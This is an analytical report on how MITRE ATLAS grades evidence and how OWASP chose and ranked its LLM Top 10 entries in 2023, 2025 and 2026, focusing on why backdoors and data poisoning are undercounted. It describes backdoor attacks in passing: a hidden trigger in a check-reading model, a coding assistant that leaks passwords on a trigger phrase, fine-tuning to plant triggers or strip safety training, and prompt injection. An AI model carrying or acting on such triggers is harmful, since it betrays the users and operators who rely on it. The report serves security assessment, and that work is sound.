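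The grade became easier to misread in July 2026, when MITRE rewrote the description of Manipulate AI Model. The description now covers models that behave normally and turn malicious "only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". This is almost a definition of a backdoor, and ATLAS grades the technique "realized". A reader who looks only at the description and the grade will conclude that criminals have used backdoored models.

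Supply-chain compromise has the same problem. In the AI Agent Tool entry, MITRE cites a real case in which a malicious tool that AI agents connect to stole users' emails. The security company Koi calls the tool a backdoor in the title of the cited report, but the attack didn't require changing any model.

Training Data Poisoning is less clear. Its earlier description, which PromptRiskDB still has, was about hidden vulnerabilities that a backdoor trigger activates later, and its grade was already "realized". The July description also includes biased behavior and general loss of performance, so teaching a chatbot to repeat abuse would fit it even without a trigger. The technique's record doesn't include the incident behind the grade, so "realized" is evidence that attackers have poisoned training data, but not that they have planted a backdoor that way. Readers can check the case studies listed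 on the technique's page for a backdoor.

Broader techniques generally seem more likely to be graded "realized". In the counts above, 48 percent of main techniques have that grade, compared with 30 percent of sub-techniques, probably because more incidents can match a wider definition.

### Whether grades change

The definitions imply that MITRE should raise a grade when better evidence arrives, but the release notes that introduced them contain no procedure or schedule for doing so.

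Comparisons between releases show no changes in grades so far, though they cover few entries. The first ten entries in version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* data, which includes edits from November 2025, have the same grades in the July 2026 data. None of the ten concerns backdoors. Among the backdoor techniques, Poison AI Model is graded "demonstrated" both in an older copy at PromptRiskDB and in the July data, and Training Data Poisoning kept its grade when its name and description changed. Less than a year is a short time for a grade to change, especially for attacks that few people report.

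To find out whether a grade has changed, one has to compare the grades across releases. The "modified" dates in the data don't help, because most entries have the same date, May 27, 2026, regardless of what changed.

The entry for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing suggests that MITRE can be slow to update grades. MITRE created the entry in April 2026 and modified it in May, but left the grade at "feasible" even though the description includes frauds. It is therefore safer to read a grade as a lower bound on the evidence for a technique.

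### What the filter removes

A user who filters the matrix for "realized" techniques sees 57 of the 143 entries counted above. The filter hides 71 techniques that have worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and 15 "feasible" ones that have only research behind them.

Among the entries relevant to backdoors, this view hides Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture, Modify Prompt Construction Logic and Insert Backdoor Trigger. Training Data Poisoning, Embed Malware and most of the supply-chain entries remain. A bank using this view would see good reason to protect its training images and scan model files for malware. It would not see the entries about a backdoor in the weights of a model it had bought, or about someone triggering a backdoor by drawing a black square on a check.

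Keeping both "demonstrated" and "realized" techniques is a much better choice for anyone concerned about backdoors. It leaves 128 of the 143 entries, including every one in the backdoor table except Hardware. It would still exclude a new backdoor method that researchers had tried only on their own model, because MITRE would grade any entry for it "feasible".

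## How OWASP built its LLM list by nomination and vote

Volunteers chose the entries for the 2023 and 2025 editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 by proposing risks, merging those that overlapped and voting on which to include. Neither the schedule for the 2025 edition nor the project's newsletters set a minimum amount of evidence for a proposal, and unlike ATLAS, OWASP did not grade the evidence for its entries. A risk shown only in a laboratory could therefore make the list with enough votes, while a well-documented one could be left out.

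"Backdoor Attacks" was a candidate entry in autumn 2024, but the edition OWASP published that November has no entry with that name.

### The 2023 edition

The first draft of the list came from research papers and blog posts, not from a record of incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, collected them in spring 2023 and used ChatGPT to summarize them. He then gave ChatGPT examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in the same format. Wilson describes this in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his book on LLM security. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP who had written its first Top 10, and Williams encouraged him without knowing that ChatGPT had generated most of it.

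The project started in May 2023. According to version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023), it had nearly 500 experts, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They came from AI companies, security companies, cloud and hardware providers, and universities. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and reduced these to ten in several rounds of voting. A separate sub-team then refined each entry, with at least 12 experts per team according to the release candidate (OWASP, 2023). Version 1.0 came out on August 1, 2023, and version 1.1 on October 16.

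The 2023 list already included backdoors in its third entry, Training Data Poisoning. In version 1.1, that entry's description mentions tampering with data to introduce "backdoors or biases", among other problems, but doesn't explain what a backdoor is or mention triggers.

### The practitioner survey

OWASP began work on the second edition with a survey in early 2024. The survey received more than 100 responses, according to Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, an article for the security company ReversingLabs. About three-quarters came from people who were new to the project, had only followed it or were just becoming active. Wilson said many respondents reported that their companies were interested, and that a lot of these companies were AI security startups. *OWASP-Survey* (RubensZimbres, 2024) contains the code that prepared the responses, with links to the data and a dashboard.

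The survey asked people what they thought of the existing list and which new areas the project should explore. Data privacy was the leading concern. Respondents also wanted more advice on safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because security teams had not usually handled those subjects. Mello does not mention backdoors among the survey's themes.

Wilson told Mello that the survey was meant to find emerging risks that "may not be showing up in our data". The project therefore did not wait for risks to appear in incident reports. But practitioners can report only what they notice or have read about, so a survey is better at finding new problems in their own products than at finding attacks designed to stay hidden.

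Wilson also wanted the LLM list to use more data from CVEs and similar sources, as other OWASP lists do. He found that CVE descriptions often did not suit the risks of language models. He compared these risks with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. A developer can say whether a product lets untrusted text into its database queries, but every language model takes untrusted prompts, so the question is how vulnerable it is and in what ways.

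### From 34 proposals to 12 candidates

OWASP (2024) announced a schedule ending with publication of the new list on October 1, 2024. Wilson remained the overall project lead, and Ads Dawson, who had led the entries for version 1.1, took charge of the new list. They were part of a core team of 16.

| Step | Planned dates in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on existing entries | April 15 to 30 | Complete by the July newsletter |
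| Call for new entries | May 15 to June 15 | 34 proposals |
| Vote on proposals | June 16 to 30 | Complete by the July newsletter |
| Merging and down-selection | July 15 to August 1 | 13 entries left in September, with two being combined |
| Data analysis and ranking vote | August 1 to September 1 | Vote on 12 candidates, closing October 15 |
| Publication | October 1 | November 17 |

The list came out 47 days late. The ranking vote closed 44 days after its planned date, so almost all of the delay had built up by then. OWASP's documents give different publication dates: November 17 on the OWASP (2024) download page, November 18 in the list itself and November 19 on the press release.

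Krishna Sankar, who edited the project's newsletter, summarized all 34 proposals in the June issue (OWASP, 2024). Three were rewrites of existing entries and 31 were new. The proposals ranged from deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud to poor error handling, and several overlapped. For example, two concerned system prompt leaks and two concerned attacks that exhaust an application's computing resources. Sankar asked whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40, but OWASP kept it at ten.

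The Backdoor Attacks proposal had a one-line description in that issue: "Embedding hidden triggers in the model during training, causing harmful actions under specific inputs". This matches the check reader example, but it leaves out backdoors in a model's code if taken literally.

Sankar reported the results in July. In that issue, OWASP (2024) gave these main trends:

- AI agents were becoming more important to voters.
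- Voters supported newer subjects such as agents and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt.
- Prompt injection had very high priority, as expected.
- Attacks involving system prompts had risen in importance.

Backdoors were not among them. Sankar's text gives no vote totals or turnout, but it directs readers to the raw votes and collated results in the project's GitHub repository.

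The merging step shaped the list far more than the ranking vote did. The ten existing entries and 31 new proposals made 41 possible entries, which merging and down-selection reduced to 12 candidates by October. The ranking vote had to eliminate only two more. The core team discussed how to combine proposals in meetings and in an online chat channel, but the newsletters do not give a rule for deciding which proposals deserved a separate entry.

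The Backdoor Attacks entry passed this step. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a page of the project's wiki, lists it as one of four "Emerging Candidates" that could be promoted to the final list. Each candidate's lead had to submit the entry by October 4 after taking community feedback.

| Emerging candidate | Lead | Place in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | Krishna Sankar | Eighth, as Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
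| System Prompt Leakage | Aditya Rana | Seventh |
| Backdoor Attacks | Ads Dawson | No separate entry |
| Insecure Design | John S | No separate entry |

### What the ranking vote measured

In October, each voter could choose ten of the 12 candidates, according to OWASP's special newsletter issue (2024).

A candidate could have wide support and still lose under this system. Suppose 200 people each chose ten of twelve candidates, for 2,000 votes in all. If one candidate got 150 votes and another got 140, the other ten would share 1,710 and average 171. The candidate with 150 votes could then finish eleventh and miss the list, although three-quarters of voters had chosen it.

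These numbers are hypothetical, because the newsletters don't give the real ones. Popular candidates would all have totals close to the maximum, so the order of the list could depend on small differences. The October newsletter doesn't explain how OWASP would turn the votes into a ranking, though counting them is the obvious method.

The final list combined eight continuing subjects with two new ones:

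| 2025 rank | 2025 entry | Corresponding 2023 entry and rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection, 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure, 6 |
| 3 | Supply Chain | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, 5 |
| 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning, 3 |
| 5 | Improper Output Handling | Insecure Output Handling, 2 |
| 6 | Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency, 8 |
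| 7 | System Prompt Leakage | None |
| 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None |
| 9 | Misinformation | Overreliance, 9 |
| 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Model Denial of Service, 4 |

Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft no longer have separate entries. Unbounded Consumption now includes copying a model through repeated queries, and Excessive Agency now covers models that act through plug-ins. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose four places, which fits the survey's privacy concerns, though OWASP did not attribute the change to them.

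In its press release, OWASP (2024) said it added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in response to requests for guidance on RAG, which had become a common way to build applications. For System Prompt Leakage, the other new entry, it cited both community demand and "real-world exploits". The first entry therefore owed more to the spread of RAG than to observed attacks. OWASP did not mention criminal profit for either entry.

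This makes it hard to describe the 2025 list as simply a record of attacks seen in practice. OWASP seems to have been aiming for something slightly different, a list of what worries people who run LLM applications. Sankar wrote in the July newsletter that the list was meant to tell them which risks to worry about when they deploy one. Wilson likewise said in a release that the 2025 edition had "captured what practitioners were seeing" (OWASP, 2026).

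### Who could vote

OWASP put voting links in its newsletter, and readers chose whether to vote. ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, the notes to a podcast with two project members, says anyone could join the discussion as an observer or contributor. None of the newsletters describes a check on voters' expertise or a limit on votes from one company.

In its November press release, OWASP reported more than 500 experts in the project and more than 5,500 community members. These figures give only a rough idea of how many people might have voted, because some members may have voted in every round and many in none. In November, Sankar described "two rounds of community voting" in OWASP (2024), though the schedule had three votes. He may have left out the April vote on existing entries.

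Security companies had a clear interest in the result, because a company that sells protection against an attack benefits when a well-known list ranks that attack highly. Such a company may also know more than most people about the attacks its customers face. Itamar Golan, chief executive of the AI security company Prompt Security, was on the core team, and his company was among the project's first 11 sponsors. The others included HiddenLayer, Lakera, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk. OWASP announced the sponsorship program together with the finished list and described the project as industry-neutral. None of this shows that companies voted as a bloc or changed an entry's rank.

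Campaigning is easier to document. Sankar edited the newsletter and led the RAG entry. In the September issue (OWASP, 2024), he asked readers to vote for his entry, calling this a "shameless plug". The June to November issues contain no similar appeal for Backdoor Attacks. However, RAG had already done well in the June vote, so it might have won a place without his help.

A vote like this can favor subjects that many volunteers work on. RAG had an advantage because developers were building it into their applications and wanted advice. Fewer developers train language models, so they would have less direct experience with poisoned training data. That could have lost Backdoor Attacks votes even if every voter accepted the research behind it. Voters would then have been favoring familiar risks, which are not necessarily the ones criminals profit from.

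### The call for data

OWASP also asked for data on LLM risks. *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (Guilherme Junior, 2024) invited security professionals, organizations and researchers to send datasets between May 20 and June 30, 2024. Contributors had to use a template so that the project could combine their files. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who led the data work, planned to analyze the submissions in July.

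The project aimed for a list based on evidence from real systems, but its earlier data work had relied on research papers. OWASP's *Data Gathering Methodology* (2024), a wiki page last edited that January, promises to prioritize vulnerabilities using "real-world data" but describes a literature review, in which a script sorted papers by research method, subject, region and period. That collection could have included a backdoor paper without any incident to support it.

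OWASP intended the new data to influence the ranking. The schedule put data analysis and the ranking vote in the same step, and Sankar told readers in July that contributed data would "form the basis for v2". But the project leads' letter at the front of the finished list (OWASP, 2024) credits brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals. It doesn't mention contributed datasets, and neither does the press release or the November newsletter.

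It is therefore unclear whether the call for data affected the order. Some volunteers may have looked at the submissions before they voted. PromptArmor, a sponsor, said it was contributing threat intelligence to the project but did not connect this to the call or to a particular entry. The published accounts describe no formula that combined data with votes, so the 2025 ranking is best treated as a collective judgment, not a measurement of how often attacks occurred. OWASP first set an incident record beside its vote in 2026.

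### What happened to Backdoor Attacks

The October newsletter made Backdoor Attacks' place on the new list look more certain than it was. It included Wilson's informal comparison of the 2023 list and the planned one, which he had sent to the team. The comparison named RAG, Backdoor Attacks and System Prompt Leakage as "key new entries", but the ranking vote was still open, so it could not have been reporting the result.

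The comparison also described the attack as "embedding malicious code during the model's lifecycle", which suggests ordinary malware in a model file, whereas the June proposal described a trigger that a model learns in training. A voter who relied on the October summary could have thought that the supply chain entry already covered the problem. OWASP gave voters a link to the full candidate text, which may have been clearer.

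By mid-November the candidate was gone. The November newsletter, the press release and the leads' letter do not mention it, and no known publication explains its absence. There are two likely explanations.

Backdoor Attacks may have lost the ranking vote. There were 12 candidates in October. If four of them were the emerging candidates on the wiki, the other eight probably matched the eight subjects that continued from 2023. All eight of those made the final list, along with two emerging candidates, RAG and System Prompt Leakage. That would leave Backdoor Attacks and Insecure Design as the two that lost. This is an inference, because the newsletter's text doesn't name the 12 candidates.

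The other explanation is that the team merged it into Data and Model Poisoning, perhaps after it had lost. The 2025 poisoning entry says much more about backdoors than the 2023 version did:

| Part of the entry | 2023, version 1.1 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Backdoors in the description | Named as one possible result of poisoning | Named as before, then explained in a separate passage |
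| Triggers in the description | Not mentioned | A trigger changes the model's behavior |
| Difficulty of testing | Not linked to backdoors | Described as a specific problem with backdoors |

The new passage in the OWASP entry ends by comparing a backdoored model to a "sleeper agent". Its scenario about bypassing a login also mentions data theft and hidden commands.

Dawson could easily have carried material from the Backdoor Attacks candidate into the final entry, because he led the candidate and was technical lead for the whole 2025 edition. The June description and the final passage both describe a trigger that causes harmful behavior, but that is the standard definition of a backdoor, so the similarity doesn't prove that any sentence came from the candidate. Comparing the October candidate text with the final entry would show how much of it was kept.

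OWASP kept the subject and may have kept some of the text. The published accounts do not describe volunteers voting to merge the two entries, so it is unclear whether they did.

A risk could get its own entry even if existing entries could cover it. In July, Sankar suggested dividing system prompt leakage among Sensitive Information Disclosure, Prompt Injection and Insecure Output Handling, but it got its own entry in November. Wilson also accepted overlap, saying he didn't regard the list as a "mutually exclusive taxonomy". So Backdoor Attacks cannot have been ineligible merely because the poisoning entry already mentioned backdoors. But with only ten places on the list, overlap could still have been a good reason to vote for something else.

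The poisoning entry, which also covers backdoors, recommends ten defenses, including tracking where data comes from, checking suppliers and watching for unusual outputs, but it does not mention searching for a trigger. Monitoring the outputs of the backdoored check reader would reveal little until someone presented a check with the black square. Red-team testing, which the entry also recommends, might find the trigger if the testers knew to look for one. A separate entry for backdoors could have explained how to do that search.

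### Criticism of the 2025 list

The most detailed criticism came from Rich Harang, a specialist in LLM security who had contributed to the previous version of the list but not to this one. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (January 2025), he called the list a net good and praised several entries, including Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling. He criticized the list's content but did not complain about the voting or the missing backdoor entry.

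Harang's main objection to Data and Model Poisoning was that it left out access control for training data, which he considered the most important defense. The text of the entry supports him on the omission. It recommends keeping versions of a dataset so that its owner can detect changes, and controlling which data sources a model can reach, but neither stops a person with access from altering the data. In the check reader example, version control might help the bank find the 300 altered images afterward, but restricting who could edit the training set might have kept the attacker out.

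Harang found other defenses in the entry confused. The entry recommends RAG to reduce false answers, but he could not see what this had to do with poisoning a model. It also lists federated learning, a method of training across separate datasets, as an adversarial technique for testing a model. Harang pointed out that this mixes up a privacy measure used in training with a test of robustness. The entry also includes prompt injection in scenarios about poisoned data, which blurs the difference between changing a model and manipulating its input.

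Harang also thought that the entry was too similar to Supply Chain. The two are hard to separate when the attack is a backdoor. If an attacker poisons a public dataset and a company trains a model on it and sells the model to a bank, the same backdoor is a poisoning problem for the company and a supply chain problem for the bank. A third entry for backdoors would have overlapped with both, but it could have brought together advice that readers must now look for in two places.

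Harang was also skeptical about some of the supply chain advice. He knew of no demonstration that looking for anomalies in training data, as the entry suggests, works at scale. He also questioned whether patching is practical for models, because the only good way he knew to repair one trained on bad data was to train it again. Both points apply to backdoors, since a small number of poisoned examples may be hard to spot and their effects can't simply be removed from the finished model.

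OWASP had partly answered the complaint about overlap before Harang made it. The November newsletter quoted Wilson as saying overlap had never bothered him, because the document was meant to get people thinking about risks. It also described the Top 10 as an awareness document and "not an everything list". That is a reasonable defense of overlapping categories, but it doesn't explain why an entry about poisoned data omits access control. It is unclear whether the project ever replied to Harang directly.

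## How incident data entered the OWASP ranking in 2026

For the third edition of its LLM Top 10, dated August 3, 2026, OWASP combined a community vote with a count of reported incidents. The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The two earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment.

Counting incidents could have pushed the list toward attacks that criminals had already carried out and away from those known mainly from research papers. Backdoors would then probably have ranked lower. Data and Model Poisoning, the entry that covers them, did fall from fourth place to fifth, but the incident data may not have contributed to the drop.

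### From 7,714 records to a quarter of the weight

OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team then built classifiers to read and sort the records, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14 percent, could not count toward any entry.

Losing those records may cause backdoors to be undercounted. Suppose the bank in the earlier example knows only that its check reader misread several checks, and reports that. Even if an attacker had planted a backdoor, the record would contain too little about the cause for anyone to sort it. This bias is only a possibility, because ReversingLabs doesn't describe what the unsorted records had in common.

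Sorting by software also introduces errors, and ReversingLabs gives no error rate. A 5 percent error rate would put about 330 of the 6,639 records under the wrong risk. Those records would hardly affect a risk with 2,000 genuine records, but they could far outnumber the genuine records for a risk with only 30.

Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. The leads still gave the data a weight of only 25 percent. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), they call the list a consensus product and refuse to let "one noisy year of data" overturn the judgment of people who do the work. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry by "a tier" when the vote and the incidents were far apart, but not to rewrite the list. That is a sensible reason for a small weight, but it would justify 15 or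 35 percent about as well.

Advait Patel, a security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measures what has caused harm. Neither directly measures how bad an attack would be. A simple count of incidents gives a wrong answer that wasted an afternoon the same weight as the theft of a customer database.

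### What moved, and why

The ranks in the table come from Invicti's comparison of the two editions. The information about the vote and the incident record comes from Invicti, Help Net Security and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). Respan sells security tests for AI agents. A dash means that none of the three sources reports how the entry did in either the vote or the incident record.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Vote and incident record |
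|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the record |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | In agreement |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | In agreement |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | – |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | – |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Voters drove the rise |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the record |
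| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | – |

Misinformation is the clearest case of incident data changing the order of the ranking. The entry covers wrong or misleading output that is credible enough for a person or another program to act on. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

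*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security company Mend.io, argues that practitioners are alert to attacks such as injection, leaks and poisoning, while the incident record shows that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. "Most expensive" is an overstatement, because OWASP counted incidents, not losses. But the point about attackers is useful. Incident data affected the list most visibly by raising a risk that needs no attacker and often involves no crime, so the data did not simply favor attacks made for profit.

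Data and Model Poisoning's one-place fall is much harder to interpret, because only Excessive Agency overtook it. Poisoning ranks below Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Supply Chain, as it did in 2025, and above the other five entries. ReversingLabs likewise says that Excessive Agency's rise pushed Supply Chain and poisoning down one place each. The fall is therefore no evidence that poisoning lost support among voters or in the incident data.

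Fifth place could also hide opposite results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OWASP averaged the two ranks with its weights:

- Fourth in the vote and eighth in the record: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.0
- Sixth in the vote and second in the record: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.0

The incidents would have lowered poisoning's rank in the first case and raised it in the second. Readers need both ranks to judge how the incident data affected poisoning's position, and the OWASP document is the place to look for them.

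The effect of the incidents is the difference between the final 2026 order and the order that the 2026 vote alone would have given. A comparison with the 2025 ranking doesn't isolate that effect, because voters may have changed their minds between editions and OWASP changed the scope of several entries, including poisoning. The different baselines probably explain why Invicti has Misinformation rising two places while Respan says the evidence moved it up several. Invicti counts from ninth place in 2025, and voters in 2026 may have put the entry lower than that.

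The poisoning entry still covers backdoors. According to Respan's summary, its new material on fine-tuning includes attackers using fine-tuning to install triggers or remove a model's safety training. OWASP decided against new categories for this and other additions because, according to Respan, thin categories would have fragmented the list with no benefit. A backdoor entry like the 2024 candidate would have faced the same objection.

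### Testing the blend

The phrase "three-quarters vote and one-quarter incidents" does not define a formula. The Prompt Injection result shows that OWASP almost certainly did not follow the simplest reading, which is an average of ranks with the lowest score in first place, as in the illustration above.

Voters put Prompt Injection first. On incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten, so its rank in the record was eleventh at best. Its score would then be at least:

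0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive Information Disclosure had the same rank in the vote and the incident record. If it came second in both, its score would be 2.0, and it would lead the list. If it came third in both, its score would be 3.0, still ahead of Prompt Injection. Prompt Injection would stay ahead only if Sensitive Information Disclosure came fourth or lower in both, which is hard to reconcile with its second place overall.

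OWASP may have blended scores instead of ranks. Ranks discard the size of a lead, whereas scores keep it. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 10 for votes and another for incidents:

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 10 | 0 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.50 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 8 | 5 | 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25 |

Prompt Injection now ranks first, as it does on the published list, but it needs a big lead in the vote to do so. If Sensitive Information Disclosure kept its incident score of 5 but had a vote score of 9, its total would be 8.0 and it would rank first. In general, if Prompt Injection scores 10 in the vote and 0 for incidents, a rival with incident score *i* stays behind only if its vote score is below 10 − *i*/3.

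The 2024 ballot let voters choose up to ten of 12 candidates, which would have made such a lead almost impossible. If everyone used all ten choices and everyone chose Prompt Injection, the other 11 candidates would still average 82 percent as many votes, and a popular one would get more. So if OWASP did blend scores, it probably used a different ballot in 2026 or stretched the differences between vote totals.

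The remaining possibility is that the project leads made an adjustment, but the published accounts seem to conflict on whether they did. Invicti says Prompt Injection keeps the top spot mainly because of the defense effect, which is OWASP's explanation for the low count. This suggests that the leads corrected for that effect. ReversingLabs says the balance between vote and incidents determines every final ranking, which suggests that they did not. "A tier" might also mean that OWASP sorted risks into broad groups and let the data move a risk from one group to the next.

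Another oddity suggests that OWASP did not simply compare ranks. Invicti and Respan both say Misinformation had the widest gap on the list between its vote and its incident record. But Prompt Injection's gap in ranks was at least ten places, from first to eleventh or lower, and Misinformation's, from "near the bottom" to "near the top", is unlikely to be wider. Either the leads measured the gap in scores, or they set Prompt Injection aside as a special case.

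The record must also have had at least 11 categories, since one ranked below tenth. At least one category in the top ten by incident count therefore has no entry of its own on the published list. It could be a real risk that voters rejected, a risk that OWASP merged into another entry, or a catch-all for records that fit nowhere else. Identifying it is the first step in checking whether OWASP leaves out risks that appear often in the record.

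### The defense effect

OWASP explains Prompt Injection's low incident count by saying that defenders stop the attack before it becomes a public report, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If that is right, the count understates the danger. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, attributes the effect to the filters that companies have installed in front of their models.

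This is plausible, but it's also a convenient argument. A high count shows that a risk is serious, and with the defense effect a low count can show the same thing. The explanation is only worth much if some evidence could prove it wrong. Fortunately, it leads to several predictions that someone could check:

| Evidence | If defenses explain the low count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' logs of blocked attacks | Many attempts, few of them successful | Few attempts of any kind |
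| Companies with weak defenses | More successful attacks than at similar companies with strong ones | About the same number |
| Reports over several years | Counts fall as defenses spread | Counts were low from the start |
| Tests by red teams | Testers seldom cause harm in ordinary applications | Testers often cause harm |

Invicti's article suggests another test, because it describes prompt injection through images, audio and video as "mostly undefended". If so, these attacks should make up a large share of the successful ones. If they are almost missing from the record too, defenses can't explain their absence, and either attackers have not adopted them or the databases fail to capture them.

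Practitioners' comments on prompt injection only partly fit the defense effect. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the attack has come to seem unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said every mitigation makes the attack less likely without ruling it out. If attackers fool models so easily, incidents may instead be prevented by the system around the model, where OWASP recommends putting the effort. For example, an attacker might fool an email assistant and still achieve nothing because the assistant has no permission to send mail. But the attack might also succeed without anyone noticing, or the victim might report the stolen data and never learn how the thief got it.

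The defense effect also doesn't explain by itself why defenses would hold down the count of injections but not the count of leaks. Companies work hard to prevent leaks too, and data privacy was the leading concern in OWASP's 2024 survey, so we would expect a similar effect on Sensitive Information Disclosure. Yet the vote and the incident record agree for that category. Perhaps leaks are harder to stop than injections, or the law forces companies to report them.

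Infosecurity Magazine, Invicti, Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Respan all describe the defense effect for Prompt Injection, and none applies it to poisoning. It would fit poisoning poorly because it depends on defenders recognizing and blocking attacks, and Harang, the critic of the 2025 list, knew of no demonstration that searching training data for anomalies works at scale. A low count for poisoning, if OWASP found one, would more likely mean that few attackers try it or that victims do not notice than that defenses are blocking it.

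Where OWASP applies the effect also matters for fairness between entries. If a low count carries less weight for the voters' favorite risk than for others, the incident data cannot be used to check the vote, as the project intended. OWASP would need evidence about each entry to justify treating them differently.

### What the databases can hold

The CVE format suits the one-click attack on OpenClaw well. The flaw was in the code of a named program that many people ran, and its developers could release a corrected version.

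A backdoor in a neural network often lacks most of these features:

- **A product:** A bank that trains a check reader for its own use has no product that anyone else runs. If an attacker poisons its training data, there is nothing for a public identifier to refer to.
- **A flaw:** The software that trains and runs the model may work exactly as its developers intended. What went wrong is in the weights, which contain a rule learned from bad examples.
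- **A corrected version:** When someone uploads a backdoored model to a public site, the usual remedy is to take it down. Copies may survive under other names.

If a company sells a model under a version number and later discovers a backdoor in it, a CVE could still reasonably identify that version. Malware in a model file is easier to cover because the program that loads the file may have a flaw that deserves a CVE, but the record would then describe that program rather than the model. CVE data therefore probably contain many more attacks on the software around models than on what models have learned.

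Access is another obstacle. Respan points out that a tester can check for some risks on the OWASP list just by talking to an application, but checking for poisoning requires access to the build process, the store of models and the incoming data. Independent researchers, who find many of the vulnerabilities in public databases, rarely have that access.

A database of AI harms can include a case with no software flaw, such as a chatbot that gave a customer false information. It covers the Misinformation category well because the false statement and the damage are both visible. It covers a backdoor only when somebody has used the trigger, caused visible harm and left enough evidence for an investigator to trace the harm to the model. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has caused no harm to report, and in most cases it has no CVE either.

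Even a well-documented backdoor attack might not count toward poisoning. According to DCOD, the 2026 document arranges the ten risks in three rings:

| Ring | Risks |
|---|---|
| Outer: ways in | Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Middle: ways an attack spreads or grows | Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency |
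| Center: final harm | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation |

One attack can involve all three. Suppose a company downloads a coding assistant with a backdoor, and a trigger phrase makes the assistant send passwords to the attacker. The attacker poisoned the model, so the case belongs under Data and Model Poisoning. It also belongs under Supply Chain, which covers models and other components that attackers have poisoned, altered or replaced, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. The assistant's freedom to send data falls under Excessive Agency, and the stolen passwords fall under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

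If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one category, they would often categorize it by the harm rather than the attack, because a victim usually knows what was lost before knowing how. That is another possible explanation for Prompt Injection's low count. Attackers may use it often, while the records are filed under the leaks and unwanted actions that followed. Poisoning would be undercounted for the same reason. If the classifiers could give a record several categories, the problem would be smaller but would remain, because they can't identify a cause that a report never mentions.

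The three rings do not perfectly match the vote and the incident record. For example, Unbounded Consumption is a final harm, but voters rather than incidents drove its rise. The possibility is still easy to test by sampling the records under Sensitive Information Disclosure and counting how many began with an injection or a poisoned model.

### A public dataset of nearly the same size

The public dataset genai-incidents shows how broad the term "incident" can be. A post on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, announced it as *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, with 7,725 "real-world & research incidents", only 11 more than the number of records OWASP collected. The account behind it, emmanuelgjr, appears to belong to Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who led the data work for the 2025 edition.

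These similarities don't establish that the dataset is OWASP's incident record. Neither the announcement nor *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the dataset's description on PyPI, a public library of Python software, says that OWASP used it. OWASP's record came from vulnerability databases and one AI-harm database, whereas genai-incidents also draws on company blogs, threat reports, academic papers and the case studies in MITRE ATLAS. Several of the blogs it lists specialize in prompt injection, so that attack probably appears often in the dataset, but it ranks low in OWASP's record. The two collections may overlap heavily, but the rules for genai-incidents are not evidence about OWASP's record.

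The dataset accepts anything that fits at least one of these descriptions:

1. Real exploitation, a breach or misuse involving generative AI or AI agents
2. A publicly disclosed vulnerability in AI software, such as a CVE
3. An attack that researchers have demonstrated, with a credible proof of concept and a public account
4. A red team finding with enough detail for others to reproduce it

Every entry needs at least one working link to a source. The maintainers leave out cases of bias or unfairness unless they also involved a security problem, such as stolen data.

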